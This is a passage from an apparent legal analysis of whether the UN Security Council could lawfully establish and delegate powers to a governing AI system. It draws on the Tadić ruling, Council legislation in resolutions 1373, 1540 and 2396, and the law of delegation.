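One of those comments is directly relevant to clause (D). The defence had raised the possibility of a tribunal that punished people for having white hair. The judges replied that the Council had limited this tribunal to breaches of what was already, beyond doubt, customary law, and had not set up "some eccentric and novel code of conduct". A ruler's codes would be novel even if they were not eccentric.

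Tadić appealed, and five judges of the Appeals Chamber heard him in September. They decided by four votes to one that they could examine the legality of the tribunal's creation, but unanimously rejected his challenge.

### Finding the power in Article 41

The ICTY's Appeals Chamber began from the premise that the Council is not "unbound by law". A treaty created the Council, so it has only the powers that the treaty gives it. The model resolution therefore can't be defended by arguing that a Chapter VII decision is lawful simply because the Council made it.

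The Chamber spent little time on whether there was a threat to the peace, because a war was under way and Tadić had stopped disputing the point. The judges had no reason to consider a danger that lay mostly in the future, so the ruling gives clause (A) hardly any support.

The judges then asked which power the Council had used, because resolution 827 cites Chapter VII without naming an article. Some lawyers believe that Chapter VII gives the Council a general power to keep the peace, beyond the measures in Articles 41 and 42. The Chamber saw no need for such a power, because Article 39 directs the Council to act through those two articles, which already offer a very wide choice of measures. The tribunal did not fit Article 42, because it used no armed force. It also did not fit Article 40, which covers provisional measures that keep a situation from getting worse without affecting anyone's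 rights. The Chamber therefore placed the tribunal under Article 41.

Tadić objected that Article 41's examples, such as cutting trade and diplomatic relations, are all economic or political. The Chamber replied that they are only illustrations, and that the article gives "a negative definition" that requires only that a measure not involve the use of force.

A second objection was that every example in Article 41 is something for governments to do, whereas the UN would run the tribunal itself. The Chamber replied that Article 41 first lets the Council decide what peaceful measures to employ, then adds that it may call on member states to apply them. The judges read the list of examples as referring only to the second part, which left the first part open to institutions. They relied partly on the list beginning with "These" rather than "Those". The choice of pronoun is weak evidence, but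 the first part is broad enough to cover institutions without it.

The Chamber also reasoned that if the UN can take measures through its members, it can certainly take them through its own organs, provided it has the resources. The judges called action by states a "second best" that the UN uses because it lacks the means to act for itself.

These points help clause (B), because a body that counts chips or issues licences uses no armed force, and nobody has to show that the drafters of 1945 had it in mind. But a definition that excludes only armed force admits too much, since it would also cover a world tax office. The Chamber's first proposition provides one limit, because every measure must still serve the purposes for which states gave the Council its powers.

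Article 41 lets the Council choose measures "to give effect to its decisions", which suggests another limit that the Chamber did not explore. The Yugoslav tribunal gave effect to an earlier decision, the August 1992 order to obey humanitarian law. The model resolution contains no such decision, apart from the bare instruction in clause (C) to obey the AI. The Council could easily fix this for a monitor by adopting the ceiling on computing power itself and having the monitor check compliance. A fix would be harder for a ruler, whose job is to make the decisions that the Council has not made.

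The argument from logic is also weaker when the institution is powerful. If the Council tells governments to cut off trade, each government does so under its own law, and its courts can correct mistakes. Direct action by the UN removes that protection. This hardly mattered in 1995, since the tribunal had no police and needed Germany to arrest and surrender Tadić. But if manufacturers built remote controls into advanced chips, a governing AI might be able to shut down a data centre without asking the government. Shutting down the data centre would probably still count as a peaceful measure. Disabling the power grid that supplies both the data centre and the local hospitals might be close enough to armed force to fall outside Article 41.

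### How a body without judicial powers can create a court

Tadić next argued that the Council could not create a court because it is a political body with no judicial powers, and it cannot give away powers it does not have. The Chamber rejected this argument in paragraph 38, the paragraph of the ruling that matters most to the model resolution.

According to paragraph 38, the Council had created the tribunal as an instrument for doing its own job of keeping the peace. It had not delegated any of its functions or powers to the tribunal, or taken over judicial work that belonged to another UN organ. The Chamber compared this with the UN Emergency Force, which the General Assembly created during the 1956 Suez crisis although the Assembly has no military powers.

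Its other comparison came from *Effect of Awards*, a 1954 advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice. The General Assembly had set up an Administrative Tribunal to hear disputes between the UN and its staff. In 1953 the tribunal awarded compensation to American employees whom the Secretary-General had dismissed for refusing to answer questions from a US Senate subcommittee looking for communists. The United States did not want the UN to pay. The Assembly asked the Court whether it had the right to refuse payment. One argument for refusing was that a subordinate body cannot bind the body that created it.

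The Court held that the Assembly had to pay. It looked at the Assembly's intent and the functions the Assembly had conferred, and concluded that the Assembly had meant to create a real court. The Charter gives the Assembly no judicial functions, but it does give it the power to regulate staff relations, and the Assembly had used that power to establish the tribunal. The Assembly could still change the tribunal's statute for the future or abolish the tribunal.

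Under this opinion, a subsidiary organ can lawfully make decisions that its creator has to respect. This helps the sponsors of a governing AI, because the Council would not necessarily have to keep the right to overrule each of the AI's findings. But the Court accepted this for a judicial body that settled employment disputes. Neither of the Chamber's comparisons involved a body that could command governments. The Emergency Force entered Egypt with Egypt's consent, and the Administrative Tribunal's awards were against the UN.

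Paragraph 38 affects the three strengths of mandate differently. A monitor is most like the tribunal, because it applies existing rules to facts and reaches a finding. The Council sometimes makes such findings, but they are not its main work, so the monitor's sponsors could plausibly call it an instrument for keeping the peace.

An AI that administered sanctions would be harder to describe in that way. The Council itself decides which country a sanction falls on and when it ends. An AI that took those decisions would be using the Council's own power, which the Chamber denied the Council had delegated to the Yugoslavia tribunal. The ruling does not make such a transfer unlawful, but it does not support it either, so the sponsors would have to justify it under the law of delegation.

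If the sponsors of a governing AI said that it was using the Council's power to bind states, they would again need the law of delegation. If they said that it was using a legislative power that the Council lacks, they could borrow the Chamber's reasoning and argue that a body need not be a legislature to create one. But the same ruling denies that the UN has any legislature.

Paragraph 38 is open to criticism, because the tribunal did give orders to states. In his United Nations report, Boutros-Ghali treated an order to surrender a suspect as the application of an enforcement measure under Chapter VII. That looks very much like part of the Council's own authority, whatever the Chamber called it. If this criticism is right, the precedent offers more support for a governing AI, since the Council would already have given independent decision-makers the power to issue binding orders. But it did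 so only for criminal trials, under a statute that defined the crimes.

Tadić also argued that the tribunal had not brought peace and could not do so. Indeed, in July 1995, two years after the Council created the tribunal, Bosnian Serb forces killed about 8,000 men and boys at Srebrenica. The Chamber answered that the choice of measures requires political judgment about complicated and changing situations, and that it would be a "total misconception" to judge a measure's legality afterwards by its success. This reasoning would spare the sponsors of a governing AI from having to prove that it will work. It would also deprive states of the later argument that the AI had become unlawful merely by failing, even for ten years.

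### "Established by law"

Human-rights treaties entitle a person facing a criminal charge to a tribunal "established by law". Tadić claimed that the ICTY did not qualify, and the Chamber considered three possible meanings of the phrase.

The first reading was that a legislature must create the court. European human-rights cases favour this reading because it stops governments from setting up courts at their own discretion. In paragraph 43 the Chamber held that the requirement cannot apply to the UN, which does not divide its powers as most states do. Neither the UN nor the wider world has a legislature in the technical sense, meaning an organ with formal power "to enact laws directly binding on international legal subjects" (chiefly states).

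A ruler under clause (D) would be an organ of that kind. Its sponsors could reply that the Chamber was describing the world as it was in 1995 and did not forbid changing it. The world had no standing international criminal court before 1993 either, and the Chamber held that the Council could create the tribunal despite the lack of a legislature. They could add that the Council began imposing general duties on all states in 2001.

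I think this reply is weaker than it looks.

The tribunal was new in 1993, but it punished existing crimes, whereas a governing AI would make law as well as apply it. The Chamber also held that the tribunal did not need to be created by a legislature, because no UN body holds legislative power. Sponsors of a governing AI who rely on that reasoning can hardly claim legislative power for it.

The second possible meaning was that a body with a limited power to take binding decisions must create the court. The Council is such a body when it acts under Chapter VII. The Chamber also noted that the General Assembly, the UN's representative organ, had elected the judges, approved the budget and repeatedly endorsed the tribunal's work.

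Under the third meaning, which the Chamber thought the most sensible, a court must be set up in accordance with the rule of law. A competent organ has to create it by the proper procedure, and the court has to treat people fairly. The judges found that the ICTY met this standard because its statute copied the fair-trial guarantees of the main human-rights treaty almost word for word.

That treaty right belongs to people in court, and a governing AI would mostly give orders to states. The United States could not claim the right if an AI ordered a data centre in Nevada to close. But the Chamber's broader point was that an international court must not exist "at the mere whim of a group of governments", and a state subject to binding orders could reasonably ask for the same assurance about the AI.

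### A tribunal judging its own birth

The Appeals Chamber's claim that it could review its own creation was more controversial than its conclusion. The Chamber relied on the principle that a court has jurisdiction to determine its own jurisdiction. If the Council had created the tribunal unlawfully, the tribunal would have no power over Tadić, so the judges had to settle that question before he could be tried. They denied that they were acting as a constitutional court and said they were examining the Council's decision only to determine whether the tribunal could hear the case.

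Judge Li Haopei voted to dismiss the challenge without examining it. In his separate opinion (ICTY, 1995), he argued that the principle lets a tribunal determine the extent of its jurisdiction but not review the resolution that created it. In his view, neither the tribunal's statute nor the Charter gave it that power, so the review was "ultra vires and unlawful", meaning beyond the tribunal's legal powers. He added that whether there was a threat to the peace, and what to do about it, were political questions of which judges trained only in law were "really ignorant".

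Critics also object, more simply, that the judges were deciding whether their own jobs should exist. A ruling against the Council would also have undermined itself, because it would have meant that the tribunal had no lawful authority to rule. A decision is weaker evidence of what the law is when it is the only one the court could comfortably reach. In the Chamber's defence, Tadić had no other court to turn to, and refusing to consider the question would have meant trying him without establishing the right to do so.

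The Special Tribunal for Lebanon reached the same conclusion as Li in 2012. The UN and Lebanon had agreed to create it to try those accused of killing the former prime minister Rafik Hariri, but Lebanon's parliament never ratified the agreement. In 2007 the Council brought the agreement's terms into force under Chapter VII. Defence lawyers argued that this was unlawful, but the Appeals Chamber held, by a majority, that it had no power to review the Council's resolution.

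The reasoning in the Tadić case is persuasive, but it does not bind other courts. Its authority comes partly from governments' later acceptance of the tribunal. They arrested suspects, paid for the tribunal and carried out its orders until it closed on 31 December 2017. A governing AI would start without that record.

Self-review would also be a poor safeguard for a governing AI. The Appeals Chamber derived its power of self-review from its judicial function, so a body that monitors or administers would not automatically have it. If the Council granted the power expressly, the AI would be checking the legality of its own authority, with the difficulties that critics saw in 1995. Without that power, a state that thought clause (B) unlawful might have nowhere to challenge it. Later courts have reviewed Council measures in other ways, but none could hear appeals from the Council's decisions.

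### What carries over to a governing AI

Three parts of the ruling support clause (B).

- The Council can create a kind of institution that neither the Charter nor its drafters mentioned. Novelty alone is therefore no objection to a governing AI, as long as its work involves no armed force and serves the purpose of maintaining or restoring peace.
- The UN can act directly, through its own organ, and does not have to leave every measure to governments. A monitor could collect and assess data itself instead of relying on each country's report about its own laboratories.
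- An international body can take priority over national ones. The tribunal's statute gave it primacy over national courts, and the Chamber upheld this because governments might otherwise protect suspects with sham trials. A government might protect its leading AI company in much the same way.

When the Council adopted the statute, however, France, Britain and the United States said they understood the tribunal's primacy over national courts narrowly. Outside the former Yugoslavia, at least, they expected the tribunal to take over a case only if a national court had treated the crime as an ordinary one or had conducted a biased or careless trial. Russia thought a state could refuse a request from the tribunal if it gave reasons, according to the UN Security Council record.

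The tribunal's judges wrote a procedural rule that also let them take over cases closely related to their other work. They used it to obtain Tadić from Germany, and the Appeals Chamber held that the narrower conditions were irrelevant. Within two years, eleven judges with a detailed statute had interpreted their mandate more broadly than several of the tribunal's founders had announced. A governing AI with a vaguer mandate would have far more room to broaden it.

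### What does not carry over

The differences are mostly about limits, and the ICTY had many more of them than the model resolution does.

- The tribunal had one task. It tried individuals for serious violations of humanitarian law, and could not move on to drug trafficking or tax fraud. Clause (B) names no task at all.
- Its work concerned one region and one set of wars. Boutros-Ghali tied its lifespan to the restoration of peace there, although it outlived the Bosnian war by 22 years. A governing AI would deal with every country, and no peace settlement would mark the natural end of its work.
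- It had existing law to apply. Boutros-Ghali told the Council that it would not be legislating, and Venezuela, Britain, Spain and Brazil all made the same point when they voted. A monitor could satisfy this condition if states or the Council had already fixed the rules. A ruler could not.
- Defendants had the right to a public hearing, a lawyer, a chance to question witnesses, a written judgment with reasons, and an appeal. The model resolution gives states no rights against the AI.
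- The General Assembly took part. The Council drew up a list of 22 to 33 candidates, from which the Assembly elected eleven judges for four-year terms. The tribunal's money came from the regular UN budget, which the Assembly controls. Clause (B) gives the Assembly no role, so 178 states would have no say in who built the AI, how it worked or whether to keep paying for it.

The condition about existing law left room for dispute, even among human judges. In the same ruling, the Appeals Chamber held that the tribunal could punish war crimes committed in civil wars as well as in wars between states. Judge Li found no proof that states had accepted this as custom, and called part of the reasoning "an unwarranted assumption of legislative power". Most lawyers now accept the Chamber's view of war crimes. But the episode suggests that telling an AI to apply existing rules would not, by itself, stop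 it from making new ones, because rules have gaps that somebody has to fill.

The Chamber expressly required one of the missing limits, fair procedure, because a tribunal that lacks the guarantees of fairness is not "established by law". It did not make the others express conditions. It mentioned the Assembly's support as an additional point, for example, and might have upheld the tribunal without it. Still, the judges were deciding about an institution that had all of these features, and a court asked to approve one that had none could easily distinguish the two. The safest course for the sponsors would be to copy as much of resolution 827 as they can:

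*(B) Establishes, as a measure under Article 41, a subsidiary organ for the sole purpose of determining, by means of an AI system, whether States have complied with the limits on computing power in the annex to this resolution; and decides that every State concerned shall have a hearing, written reasons and an appeal to judges whom the General Assembly elects;*

This version creates a monitor and gives the AI existing rules to apply. But someone has to write the annex, and if the Council does, it will impose a general limit on all 193 UN members. The Council did not do that when it created the tribunal that tried Tadić, because the tribunal's judges applied the existing law of war.

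## Making general law: resolutions 1373 and 1540

Clause (D) of the model resolution authorises the governing AI to make general rules for all states. The Security Council has made a few such rules itself since 2001, nearly all of them against terrorism or the spread of weapons, and lawyers still disagree about whether the Charter allows it. The Council can share this power with an AI only if it has the power itself. Even if it does, the sponsors of clause (D) must also show that an AI may write the rules.

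### What makes a resolution legislative

According to Hou, in *Legitimatizing UN Security Council as Legislator*, a legislative resolution has to be binding, abstract and general. Its duties are abstract if they concern a type of conduct, such as financing terrorism, rather than a particular event or conflict, and general if they apply to every state. Musmeci (2023), in *Taking Stock*, adds that the duties run indefinitely.

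Sanctions on one country can resemble general law because they also bind every state. In 1966 the Council ordered all UN members to stop buying tobacco, chrome and other goods from Rhodesia, where a white-minority government had declared independence from Britain. But the order concerned one territory, and the Council lifted it in 1979, when that government gave way. The Council has also issued non-binding texts on general subjects. Velásquez-Ruiz (2011), in *In the Name of International Peace and Security*, treats both kinds of measure as forerunners that lacked some element of legislation.

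| Resolution | Does it bind states? | What does it cover? | What would end it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 232 (1966) | Yes | Trade with Rhodesia | The fall of the minority government |
| 827 (1993) | Yes | Crimes in the former Yugoslavia | The end of the trials |
| 1308 (2000) | No | HIV and peacekeeping, anywhere | Nothing, but states could ignore it |
| 1373 (2001) | Yes | Terrorism, anywhere | Only a new resolution |

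Of these four, only resolution 1373 is legislative. A governing AI that banned one country from importing chips for a year would be imposing a measure similar to the Rhodesian embargo, but one that required a licence for every large data centre in the world would be legislating.

### Resolution 1373

The UN Security Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 1373 (2001)* seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. According to Musmeci, the United States drafted the text and consulted only the other permanent members, and the Council held no public debate before the vote.

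Resolution 1373 requires every state to make it a crime to raise money for terrorism and to freeze terrorists' assets "without delay". States must also deny terrorists safe haven, punish terrorist acts as serious crimes and control their borders. A committee of all fifteen Council members monitors compliance, and the Council asked every government to send the committee a first report within 90 days.

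Several of these duties came from a 1999 treaty on the financing of terrorism, which only four states had joined when the Council adopted resolution 1373. The Council made them binding on all states before the treaty took effect. Musmeci counts 188 parties by 2023 and credits the resolution with the increase. The figure is good evidence that governments formally accepted the rules, but weaker evidence that they enforce them. States that joined after the resolution were also consenting to duties the Council had already imposed on them.

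The Council did not define terrorism in resolution 1373, so each government could decide which groups the word covered. That helped the resolution win acceptance but also made it easier to abuse.

Hardly any state objected to resolution 1373 at the time. Musmeci says this was because nobody had asked states for their views and because the attacks had created great momentum for action against terrorism. Their silence in September 2001 is therefore poor evidence that they thought the Council could legislate whenever it liked.

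### Resolution 1540

Resolution 1540, the second legislative resolution, took longer to prepare than the first. In September 2003 President George W. Bush asked the Council to act against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Early in 2004 the Pakistani nuclear scientist A. Q. Khan admitted selling weapons technology abroad. The five permanent members negotiated a draft for about five months before showing it to the rest of the Council.

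The UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 1540* on 28 April 2004. It forbids states from helping any "non-State actor", meaning a person or body acting without a state's lawful authority, get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Every state must pass and enforce "appropriate effective laws" against such attempts. It must also account for and guard dangerous materials and control their export.

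The Council asked states to report within six months to a new committee, which it set up for "no longer than two years". It has repeatedly extended the committee's mandate, most recently in 2022, to November 2032. Clause (E) of the model resolution sets no initial end date.

Compliance is hard to measure, because a state can pass a law and never use it. *"Legislative Power" of the United Nations Security Council* (Wang, 2025) cites a 2016 review in which the committee counted 64,076 possible measures, or 332 for each of the UN's 193 members. The number is a poor guide to whether a terrorist could still buy a pathogen, but it gives an idea of how much detail a short phrase such as "appropriate effective laws" can require.

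### What states said in 2004

Six countries, including Canada, Mexico and South Africa, asked for a public debate before the vote, and the Council held one on 22 April. More than a quarter of the UN's members asked to speak, and the chair limited each to four minutes. The record of that debate, the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting* (2004), is still the fullest statement of what governments think about Council legislation.

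The sponsors argued that existing treaties dealt mainly with states and left a gap that terrorists could use. Britain pointed to the nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo metro and the anthrax letters of 2001, and said that only the Council could act with the necessary speed and authority. Singapore, which was not a sponsor, agreed that a treaty would be ideal but warned that negotiations could take years and that "time is not on our side".

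India accepted that the danger was urgent and had itself proposed General Assembly resolutions on keeping such weapons from terrorists. It objected to the Council's "new and wider powers of legislation", which it feared would upset the balance between the Council and the Assembly. The Council wanted both to define the rules and to check whether states obeyed them, so India asked, "But who will monitor the monitors?" India also refused in advance to accept outside standards on matters for its own parliament if they conflicted with its constitution or its interests.

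Pakistan had more objections. It doubted that the Council had any right to tell states what laws to pass, and argued that existing treaties already required most of them. It said the danger from terrorists might be real but was not imminent, and so was not a threat to the peace under Article 39. It also found the draft vague about which materials states had to control, and feared that the committee would harass countries that, like Pakistan, had stayed out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

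Indonesia made the strongest objection, telling the Council that such global legislation was inconsistent with the Charter. Most of the doubters would accept an exception. Algeria noted that the Charter gives the Council no mandate to legislate for the world, but supported action because no binding rules existed. Switzerland thought the Council could take on such a role "only in exceptional circumstances and in response to an urgent need", and wanted the rules to be provisional.

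The sponsors mostly avoided the word "legislation", except Spain, which said the Council was "legislating for the entire international community" and hoped for consensus for that reason. France said the Council would set the goals and each state would choose its own penalties, regulations and practical measures.

After three revisions, all fifteen members voted for the resolution, including Pakistan, which had gained much from the changes. The text was no longer retroactive, which mattered to Pakistan because its citizens had just been caught running a smuggling network, and it did not force any state to join a treaty. Even so, Pakistan said at the vote, held during the UN Security Council's *4956th meeting* (2004), that the Council "cannot legislate for the world", and presented this as the general view in the earlier debate.

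The unanimous vote for resolution 1540 is weaker support for Council legislation than it appears. Several governments backed the resolution because they regarded it as an exception, or because its sponsors had assured them that national parliaments would still write the laws.

### The contested case of resolution 1422

Wang groups resolution 1422 with resolutions 1373 and 1540 as a source of the claim that the Council can legislate. In resolution 1422, adopted in July 2002, the Council asked the International Criminal Court to hold off on cases against some peacekeepers. The court's founding treaty, the Rome Statute, lets the Council ask for a twelve-month pause in an investigation or prosecution. Critics understood this as a power to deal with one case at a time, for instance when a trial might wreck peace talks, but the Council used it for a whole class of people before any case existed.

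In that respect resolution 1422 was general and abstract. It is doubtful whether it was fully legislative, because it lasted only a year and was addressed mainly to a court. However, the Council said it intended to renew the resolution every July for as long as necessary, and states had a duty not to act inconsistently with the request to the court.

The objections were stronger than any raised against resolution 1373. Wang names nineteen delegations in connection with the Council's debate, including Brazil, Germany, India and South Africa. Many of the critics had spent years negotiating the Rome Statute and now saw the Council's fifteen members changing how it worked.

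Two years later the Council was more careful, stating in resolution 1540 that the new duties did not alter any state's rights under the main weapons treaties. Clause (D) contains no such protection. If the AI's rules had the force of Council decisions, they would prevail over other treaties under Article 103, and the states that had negotiated those treaties might not find out until the AI issued a rule.

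### The dispute among lawyers

Supporters of Council legislation point out that neither Article 39 nor Article 41 limits the Council to acting on one country at a time. Paul Szasz, a former UN lawyer, welcomed the practice in 2002 because ordinary law-making had "lagged behind the urgent requirements of the new millennium". Musmeci also cites him for the view that the Charter gives the Council no law-making powers, so he may have supported the practice more for its usefulness than for its basis in the Charter's text.

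Eric Rosand, another supporter, called the practice innovative and denied that it was ultra vires. Musmeci points out that even Rosand defended it mostly on "purely pragmatic" grounds. Such grounds are an awkward basis for a legal power, since almost any government that exceeds its authority can claim the matter was urgent.

According to Musmeci, Stefan Talmon accepts that the Council can make general law, but with conditions. He thinks the Council must be able to deal with abstract threats as well as specific ones, but its measures need a "genuine link" with keeping the peace, and states outside the Council should have a chance to speak before it adopts them. An order to pay an income to displaced workers would probably lack that link.

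Matthew Happold and Björn Elberling argue that legislative resolutions exceed the Council's legal powers. Happold says the Charter gives each UN organ its own role and the Council's is "essentially reactive", so it may respond to a particular crisis but not write rules for crises in general. Elberling argues that the Council has taken over work that belongs to the General Assembly. The Charter lets the Assembly consider general principles of cooperation in keeping the peace and gives it the task of encouraging the development of international law.

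One difficulty for Elberling is that the General Assembly can't bind states, so a Council that legislates is exercising a power no UN organ had before, not one taken from the Assembly. This may make its legislation harder to justify, because the judges in the Tadić case observed that the UN has no legislature, and nothing in the Charter suggests that the drafters meant the Council to become one.

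Wang denies that the Council has a legislative power but accepts that these resolutions bind states. He classifies them as *détournement de pouvoir*, a French legal term for using a genuine power for a purpose it was not given for, and argues that they should not count as ultra vires. This fits how governments behave, since they have kept obeying resolution 1373 whatever they think of its basis. But French administrative law treats a misuse of power as a reason to annul a decision, so the classification is an odd way to support the view that the resolutions are binding.

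Wang's argument also gives clause (D) only limited support. It justifies rules that the Council itself adopted, and would need a further step to cover rules that came from somewhere else.

The Charter's text does not settle the dispute, because the broad wording of Article 41 favors the supporters and the Charter's overall design favors the critics. Practice is therefore the most useful evidence.

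### Practice since 2014

Under Article 31(3)(b) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, lawyers interpreting a treaty may take account of how its parties have applied it, if that practice shows that they agree on what it means. Similar reasoning explains why a permanent member's abstention does not count as a veto.

Musmeci applies the rule to a second wave of legislative resolutions, aimed at people who travel abroad to join terrorist groups. Resolution 2178, of 24 September 2014, requires states to make it a crime to undertake, pay for or organise such travel. No treaty had imposed those duties before. Barack Obama chaired the meeting, and more than a hundred states sponsored the text. Musmeci finds no recorded objection to the Council acting as a legislator.

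Resolution 2396, of December 2017, went into more technical detail. It obliges states to collect airline passengers' details before they land, to build systems for analysing booking records, and to gather biometric data such as fingerprints. Sixty-six states sponsored it. Egypt objected more to the cost than to the Council's authority, complaining of "new and costly obligations on all States".

Musmeci concludes from this record that states now accept general law made by the Council, but only for fighting terrorism. This limit matters because resolution 1540, the main example outside ordinary counter-terrorism, met a lot of resistance.

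There are reasons to discount even this much acceptance. Governments had selfish motives for welcoming the resolutions, as Musmeci recognises, because a vague duty to suppress terrorism is useful to those that want to suppress their opponents. Many have also been slow to comply. In 2019 UN monitors found that only 65 states, about a third of the membership, generally complied with the rules on passenger data. Musmeci blames a lack of money and expertise in some countries and an unwillingness to share information in others.

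Wang is more pessimistic about the Council's prospects as a legislator. He thinks it learned from the resistance to resolution 1540 and has largely refrained from legislating in the past decade, and that rivalry among the major powers has ruled out any expansion of this role. His claim that the Council has refrained is hard to reconcile with resolution 2396 or with a 2019 resolution on terrorist financing, but he seems to be right about subjects other than terrorism.

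In April 2024 the United States and Japan proposed a resolution on nuclear weapons in space. It affirmed that parties to the 1967 Outer Space Treaty must not put nuclear weapons in orbit, and urged states not to develop any for that purpose. Thirteen members voted for it, China abstained and Russia vetoed it. Russia and China wanted the text to cover all weapons in space. The following month Russia proposed its own draft, which won seven of the nine votes it needed.

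The American draft contained little new law, since the treaty already had the main prohibition and the rest of the draft mostly urged states to act. It dealt with a technology in which the permanent members compete, and it still failed. They also compete in AI, and an AI counterpart of resolution 1540 would require much more of states than the draft did.

### An AI counterpart of resolution 1540

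The strongest case for general law on AI would copy resolution 1540 closely. The Council would write the duties, and each state would carry them out through its own parliament, regulators and courts. In outline, the text might read:

*1. Decides that all States shall, in accordance with their national procedures, adopt and enforce laws that prohibit anyone from training an AI system above the limit in the annex without a licence;*

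*2. Decides that all States shall require the operators of large data centres to report training runs that approach that limit;*

*3. Decides that all States shall make unlicensed training and false reporting serious criminal offences;*

*4. Establishes, for two years, a committee of all Council members to receive States' reports;*

*5. Decides that these duties shall lapse when a treaty on the same subject enters into force.*

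No AI holds any power under this text. A company in Nevada would apply to an American regulator for a licence, and an American court would try the company if it trained a system without a licence.

Paragraph 1 applies to "anyone", whereas resolution 1540 covers only people and bodies acting without a state's authority. If the sponsors copied that narrower definition, a defence ministry could train any AI system it wanted, just as the nuclear powers kept their own weapons in 2004. "Anyone" is fairer, although a government that licenses its own laboratories is unlikely to refuse them often.

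Resolution 1540 may already require states to control the export of some AI models. It requires export controls on "related materials", which it defines to include technology on national control lists that could be used to design or produce the weapons it covers. A government that put an AI model on its list because the model could help someone design a pathogen could reasonably argue that the resolution already obliged it to control the model's export. The resolution has no comparable provision for a system that escapes human control.

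Under Switzerland's test, the new text would be lawful only in exceptional circumstances and if the need were urgent. The sponsors could easily show a gap in the law, because no worldwide treaty limits the training of AI systems. Urgency would be harder to show. In 2004 Britain could point to attacks that had killed people, whereas the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 killed no one, and opponents would certainly repeat Pakistan's distinction between a real danger and an imminent one. The sponsors' best answer is Singapore's point about the time a treaty takes, which is stronger for AI than for nuclear weapons because AI systems could change several times over while diplomats negotiated.

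Musmeci proposes four further requirements for Council legislation, and the draft does unevenly on them.

- **Necessity and proportionality.** Few companies train the largest systems, so the limit would leave most businesses alone. But all 193 states would have to pass laws, including many with no large data centre. The Philippines made a similar complaint in 2004, as a country with no weapons of mass destruction that would bear the same duties as those that had them. The reply is that a company could otherwise move to whichever country had no law.
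- **Consultation.** The sponsors could meet this requirement by holding a public debate early enough to change the text. In 2004 the wider membership saw the draft only after the permanent members had spent months on it.
- **Human rights.** A researcher who faces prison for unlicensed training needs a fair trial, and a company needs a way to challenge the refusal of a licence. Sweden asked for a guarantee of access to national courts in 2004. The need is practical as well as moral. In 2006 a European court annulled the freezing of an Iranian opposition group's assets, which the European Union had ordered under resolution 1373, because the group had not had a fair hearing. The draft should contain Sweden's guarantee.
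- **Leeway for states.** Governments could choose their own regulators and penalties. They could not choose the limit on computing power, which is a number.

The last requirement is in tension with another complaint from 2004, when South Africa and Peru objected that resolution 1540 contained no list of controlled items, so states would have to guess what it covered. South Africa worried about hospitals, universities and even veterinary clinics. A fixed limit would spare AI developers that uncertainty but take away some national freedom, which seems reasonable for a danger that crosses borders.

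If states accepted that some AI development is a threat to the peace, a resolution like this would probably be lawful as a narrow and temporary measure. Happold and Elberling would presumably still reject it. A government that followed Musmeci's reading might also reject it, because he found that states accept Council legislation only on terrorism. The sponsors could justify rules against AI-assisted terrorism on that basis, but rules against loss of control would need a new agreement among states that the Council may legislate on that subject too.

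### Why this would not settle clause (D)

A fixed limit on computing power would soon be out of date. Engineers keep finding ways to build equally capable systems with less computing power, so a limit that covered every dangerous system one year might miss several the next. The Council would have to keep changing the annex, and each change would need nine votes and no veto. Clause (D) avoids this by letting the AI make the rules itself.

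The precedents don't go that far, because in each of them Council members voted on the duties themselves. In 2004 governments could read the draft, object to particular words and get some of them changed. Pakistan saw that the draft lacked an assurance that the rules would not be retroactive, and obtained one. Under clause (D), states would debate only the grant of power. The rules would be written later, so states could not read or amend them during that debate.

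The usual justifications for Council legislation also apply only to specific rules. The Council can argue that a ban on selling pathogens to terrorists meets an urgent need, but it cannot argue this for a rule that an AI will write in 2031 on a subject nobody has thought of yet. A power to legislate at any time is close to the opposite of the exception that Algeria and Switzerland accepted.

Resolution 1540 won votes on the promise that the UN Security Council would keep control. France told the Council that only the Council would take decisions, and Germany wanted the Council as a whole to remain the final judge of compliance. Britain added that any enforcement would need a new Council decision. The 1540 committee has built up a checklist of 332 measures per country, but it cannot turn an item on the list into a legal duty. If states accepted the resolution because the Council kept control,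 they can hardly have also accepted that it may hand that control to another body.

Resolution 2396 is a closer precedent. It refers states to the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, for their handling of passenger data. The Council also urged ICAO to write a new standard for booking records, which ICAO did in 2020. The Council imposed a duty and left another body to supply some of the detail later, so a sponsor could argue that an AI might set the limit on computing power in the same way.

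The ICAO arrangement is more modest than the one in clause (D). ICAO's standards are adopted by a council of governments elected by its member states, and a state that cannot follow a standard may usually notify ICAO that its practice differs. The subject was also narrow, since the Security Council had already decided that states must collect the data. An AI operating under clause (D) would choose the subject as well as the details, and no state could opt out.

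A version of clause (D) that stayed within the precedents would keep the vote in the Council:

*(D) Decides that all States shall apply the limits on computing power in the annex; and requests the body to recommend changes to those limits, which shall bind States only if the Council adopts them;*

The AI could then conclude that the limit should be halved and publish its reasons, but no government would have to apply the lower limit until the Council had voted for it. On questions of general law the AI would be an adviser, even if it still had binding powers as a monitor or administrator. Sponsors who found this too slow could let the AI change the limit itself within a range set by the Council, say between half and double the original figure. The AI would then be exercising some of the Council's power at its own discretion, and the law of delegation would determine whether the Council may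 hand over even that much.

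## Handing over decisions: the law of delegation

Clause (C) of the model resolution works only if the Council can delegate to the AI some of its authority to bind states. Chapter VII contains no rule about such delegation, so scholars have derived the law from general legal principles, a few court decisions and the Council's past practice.

### A task, a permission or a power

The least controversial way for the Council to have others carry out its work is to create an organ for a particular task. If the Council capped the computing power used to train an AI model and sent a team to count chips and report back, the team would make no decisions binding on governments.

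The Council can also authorise others to act, which gives them legal permission. In November 1990, after Iraq occupied Kuwait, resolution 678 authorised states to use "all necessary means" to reverse the occupation. Governments that wanted to fight could rely on the resolution, and no other government had to join them.

Delegation goes further than authorisation, because the other body decides something in the Council's place. Danesh Sarooshi's *The United Nations and the Development of Collective Security* (1999), the leading book on the subject, distinguishes the two mainly by how much discretion comes with the power.

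The wording of a resolution is a poor guide to whether the Council has delegated or authorised. The European Court of Human Rights noted in *Behrami and Saramati* (2007) that people use the two terms interchangeably. The Court kept "delegation" for cases where the Council empowers someone else to exercise the Council's own function, and applied it to a resolution that used the word "authorizes".

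A more useful question is who would have made the decision if the new body did not exist. The Council would not have counted chips in Nevada, but it would have decided whether to ban a country from importing them. The Tadić ruling is little help with decisions like the import ban, because the judges denied that the Council had delegated anything to the tribunal.

### The conditions

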